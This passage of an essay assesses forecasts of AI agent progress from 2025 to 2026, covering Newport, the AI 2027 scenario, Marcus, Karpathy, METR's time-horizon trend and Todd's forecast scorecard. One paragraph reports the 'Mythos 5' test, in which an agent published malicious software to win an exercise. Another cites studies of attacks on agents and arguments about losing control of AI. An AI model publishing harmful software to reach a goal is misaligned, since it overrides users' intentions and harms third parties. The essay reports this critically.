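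A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that none of this had happened. The industry had seen agents do well at programming and assumed the skill would carry over to other work, but it mostly didn't. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees that companies had promised.

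Newport is right about office work but too harsh about 2025 as a whole. He treats the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as achievements of "previous years", although Anthropic and OpenAI launched them in 2025. They are the best evidence in Altman's favour, and this dating error leaves them out of Newport's assessment of the year.

Agents also had a few successes outside programming. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) describes an agent at the consultancy McKinsey that watches an inbox for project proposals. It cut the time needed to review them from 20 days to two, though a person still has to check its work. The same article reports Gartner's finding that half of the organisations that had planned large cuts to their customer service staff by 2027 were abandoning those plans. Altman's forecast seems to have been roughly right for programming and wrong for most other work.

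### The stumbling agents of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI soon becomes better than people at AI research. The chapter for mid-2025, "Stumbling Agents", describes personal assistants that can order food or add up a spreadsheet but struggle to attract users because they are unreliable. Meanwhile, specialised coding and research agents begin to change those professions with little public attention.

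The scenario described 2025 better than Altman or Weil did. Its description is also close to Newport's, although the scenario goes on to predict superhuman AI and Newport wants people to stop reacting to such predictions. Since the scenario had predicted bad assistants in 2025, they were not evidence against it.

The scenario's numerical forecasts were less accurate at first. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's forum posts pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of the month. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so agents had made roughly half the expected gain. Another commenter noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. No model came close to four hours in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

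The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the horizon then jumped, reaching three hours in April 2026. The forecast, which had looked about nine times too high in December, was starting to look several months early. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

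Its authors later judged that events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to Todd. At 80%, something the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after two and a half years. That is a good result for a forecast that many people considered absurd. The scenario's authors had also presented it as the single most likely course of events, and thought there was a good chance that things would take longer.

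By November 2026, some people were saying the scenario was too slow, and others that it was far too fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Naam calculated that the scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's.

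Part of Naam's gap depends on whose working time is counted, because outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to do work on METR's own software. Dividing the gap by those figures still leaves the scenario 6 to 23 times too high. The scenario's forecasts have held up well for revenue and the pace of research, but badly for the length of job an agent can do in an ordinary workplace.

### Marcus, from demos to a recall

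On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that agents would get endless hype that year but remain "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". In a post soon afterwards, he agreed with the hype that companies would eventually have armies of agents, worth trillions of dollars, but "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". He expected only demos in 2025. He thought reliable agents would need common sense, sound reasoning, a solution to hallucination, and enough understanding of other minds to infer what a user intends.

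With five months of the year left, Marcus called agents mostly a dud. General-purpose assistants were unreliable, as he had said, but he was wrong that there would be only demos, because by December some professional programmers were leaving most of their coding to agents. His forecast about the decade cannot be judged yet, and it will be hard to judge unless he says which uses he counts as narrow.

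Marcus's forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the field's recent breakthroughs, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

On 10 October 2026, after The New York Times reported an incident involving Anthropic's agents, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) called on the US government to impose a temporary recall. Marcus wrote that current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that companies should withdraw them, like cars with defective brakes, until they can fix them.

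Marcus's call for a recall assumes that agents can do much more than he gave them credit for in 2025, so at first it seems inconsistent with his earlier verdict. Defective brakes make a car dangerous because its engine works, and an agent that could do little would likewise pose little danger.

But the objection about reliability is the same. In the 2025 article he had already cited a security study in which 1.45% of attacks, more than 1,500 in all, succeeded against even the best-defended system, and he argued that a single success could be devastating. An agent that misreads its instructions once in a thousand tasks is a nuisance if it can only edit a calendar, but a serious hazard if it can break into a company's database. The more an agent can do, the more reliable it has to be, so this objection can get stronger as agents improve.

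The Mythos 5 attack also fits one item on Marcus's list from January 2025, the ability to infer what people intend. No reasonable user would have wanted the model to publish malicious software to win an exercise. His 2025 explanation for agents' failures, that they mimic the kinds of words people use without understanding what they are doing, seems to fit the attack less well, because the agent worked around one unexpected obstacle after another for hours. The attack is weaker evidence about products on sale because it took place in a test with the usual safeguards off.

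A month earlier, Marcus (2026) had made a genuinely different argument in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. He wrote that the leading laboratories were, by their own admission, doing something irreversible and extremely dangerous without the public's consent. As evidence, he quoted an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This argument is about losing control of AI, and it would apply even to a perfectly competent system. He has also kept up his complaint about usefulness. Four days after calling for the recall, he publicised a study that had found it "very difficult" to identify measurable financial benefits from spending on AI.

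### Karpathy's reversal

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy rejected the phrase "year of agents" and proposed "decade of agents". "They just don't work," he told Dwarkesh Patel, and he expected the problems to take about ten years to fix. He blamed the agents' limited intelligence, poor computer use and lack of continual learning. He added on X that he wanted agents to make fewer assumptions and to ask when they were unsure, so that he could learn from them instead of receiving "mountains of code that I'm told works".

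Karpathy's own coding habits changed almost immediately. In November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions were reversed. *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, published by The Decoder about three months after the interview, reported on a post in which he described the shift. He called it the biggest change to his way of programming in roughly two decades and wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". Their persistence impressed him most, since they kept working on problems long after a person would have given up.

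The Decoder overstates the reversal when it says that Karpathy had called agents useless. He was already using Claude and Codex daily in October, and Fortune (2025) quotes him from the same interview saying "The models are amazing". He also repeated some of his complaints in the January post, writing that agents still made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and didn't ask for clarification. They might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk".

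Karpathy's post addresses only one of the reasons he had given for why agents would need a decade, their lack of intelligence. It describes no progress on continual learning, and it is about programming, where an agent doesn't need to operate a computer by sight. Karpathy changed his mind about whether agents were useful to him, but that doesn't mean he thinks they will soon replace an employee.

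He still failed to foresee a change in his own work that was two months away, even though few people knew the technology better and he was using it every day. METR's figures may help explain why the change came so fast. The 50% horizon doubled between August and November 2025. The 80% horizon hardly moved, but a programmer who watches every step can discard the failures, and so can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time.

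### Extending METR's line

In March 2025 METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Anyone could have turned this into a forecast by extending the line. The leading model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 55 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models METR has measured, came out about 18 months after it, so the line predicts:

$$55\text{ min}\times 2^{18/7}\approx 327\text{ min}\approx 5.4\text{ hours}$$

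Faisal puts the measured horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than seven times as long as the line predicts. To get from 55 minutes to 40 hours in 18 months, the horizon would have had to double every 3.3 months.

METR had noted in its original report that progress might have accelerated in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but it had only six models to base this on. The table gives the forecast for each rate.

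| Doubling time | Predicted horizon after 18 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.4 hours |
| 5 months | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 21 hours |
| 3 months | 59 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The forecast depends heavily on the rate, and in March 2025 nobody could be sure which rate to use. Todd gives this uncertainty as a main reason his early forecasts were too low. He had often chosen a number halfway between the slow and fast trends, and the fast trend continued.

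METR also changed its tasks twice, so the start and end of the comparison come from different tests. It enlarged the collection in January 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November. METR acknowledged in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the collection. It had measured how long people take for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

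These problems probably don't account for the whole difference. The estimated times would have to be about seven times too long to bring GPT-6 Astra back to the seven-month line, but the largest error that ErnestScribbler considered shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3. The line was also too low before METR added the November tasks. It predicted three hours for February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a very wide confidence interval that started at 5.3 hours. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain this gap either, because the projection starts above that range.

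Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made two forecasts within two months, the first too low and the second too high. On 14 January 2026, she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, she called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is at the top of her first range. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours, far above her first estimate and somewhat below her second.

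Some forecasters expected the acceleration too early. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The best model's horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours. His August update was sensible given what he knew, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a forecast for 2026.

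### Whether the acceleration is real

Opinion about AI has changed more sharply than METR's trend line. In early 2026 Rob Wiblin recorded a video on why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, many of them were changing their minds again. In an episode recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the new evidence of acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it looks.

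His main reservation is that the evidence comes mostly from tidy tasks. He considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it are rather odd. Agents have run a simulated vending machine and organised live events, and AI managers have run a real café and a real shop, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A handful of such experiments can reveal kinds of failure that benchmarks miss, but can't establish a trend.

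METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provided stronger evidence of acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's summary, its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

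Outsiders can't check much of this. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

The assessment makes it more likely that AI research itself has sped up, which Wiblin doubted, although an increase of 1.3 times would be much smaller than a doubling. It does less to settle his other doubt, because it doesn't show that agents are getting better at messy work at the same rate. AI research is one of the fields where one would expect agents to help first, because it involves a great deal of code that a program can test.

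### Todd's scorecard

Forecasts by famous people are a poor sample, because people remember the most quotable ones. On 24 October 2026, Todd scored a wider set of forecasts covering 18 months, including his own. Some came from LEAP, a panel that collects predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events).

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
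|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
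| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect by now | No large effect |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath only in 2030. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

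He traces some of his errors to the way benchmark scores grow. If a score tends to double in a given period, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a rise of two percentage points and expects another two will badly underestimate the next score.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. That is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as six. The delay would have mattered to a company that hired fewer people in 2025 because it expected agents within months. By the same rule, what Altman expected within a year should take between one and three years, so it could happen as late as the end of 2027.

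### Better agents and slow adoption

The forecasts Todd collected were much too low on mathematics, programming and long tasks, closer on how much people use AI at work, and right on the wider economy. Forecasters who expected slow progress and small economic effects were therefore right about the effects but wrong about the progress. Someone who had known in early 2025 how good the systems would become might well have wrongly predicted bigger effects. Altman made this kind of mistake. He was right that agents would soon be good at something valuable, but he overestimated how quickly that would change what companies produce.

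The 5.7% figure counts tasks in which AI helped, even if a person only asked a chatbot to improve a paragraph. The share of work that agents do by themselves must be smaller.

Adoption may be slow because companies are reluctant to use agents that could already do the work, or because the agents can't do it. Axios, looking back on 2025, reported that businesses had hesitated to hand over much work to models that still made mistakes. It also quoted the technology executive Aaron Levie, who said that programming has the perfect workflow for agents, while other knowledge work is "10 times messier". Managers may hesitate less as they gain experience, but the messiness of the work will remain an obstacle unless the agents improve or companies reorganise the work.

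OpenAI and Google help to separate the two explanations for slow adoption, reluctance and lack of ability, because neither company can be reluctant to use its own models. In Naam's analysis, agents at both companies could reliably do only short pieces of real work. Hong's test on Epoch's own work also supports the second explanation. Much of what looks like slow adoption is therefore a lack of ability at messy work, which benchmarks largely leave out.

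Forecasters who ignore the difference tend to repeat their forecast a year later. In the Axios article about the disappointments of 2025, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, predicted that answering questions would be "the least useful thing AI can do" within a year. She expected assistants to work constantly in the background and get things done in the real world instead, which is almost exactly what Weil had predicted for 2025.
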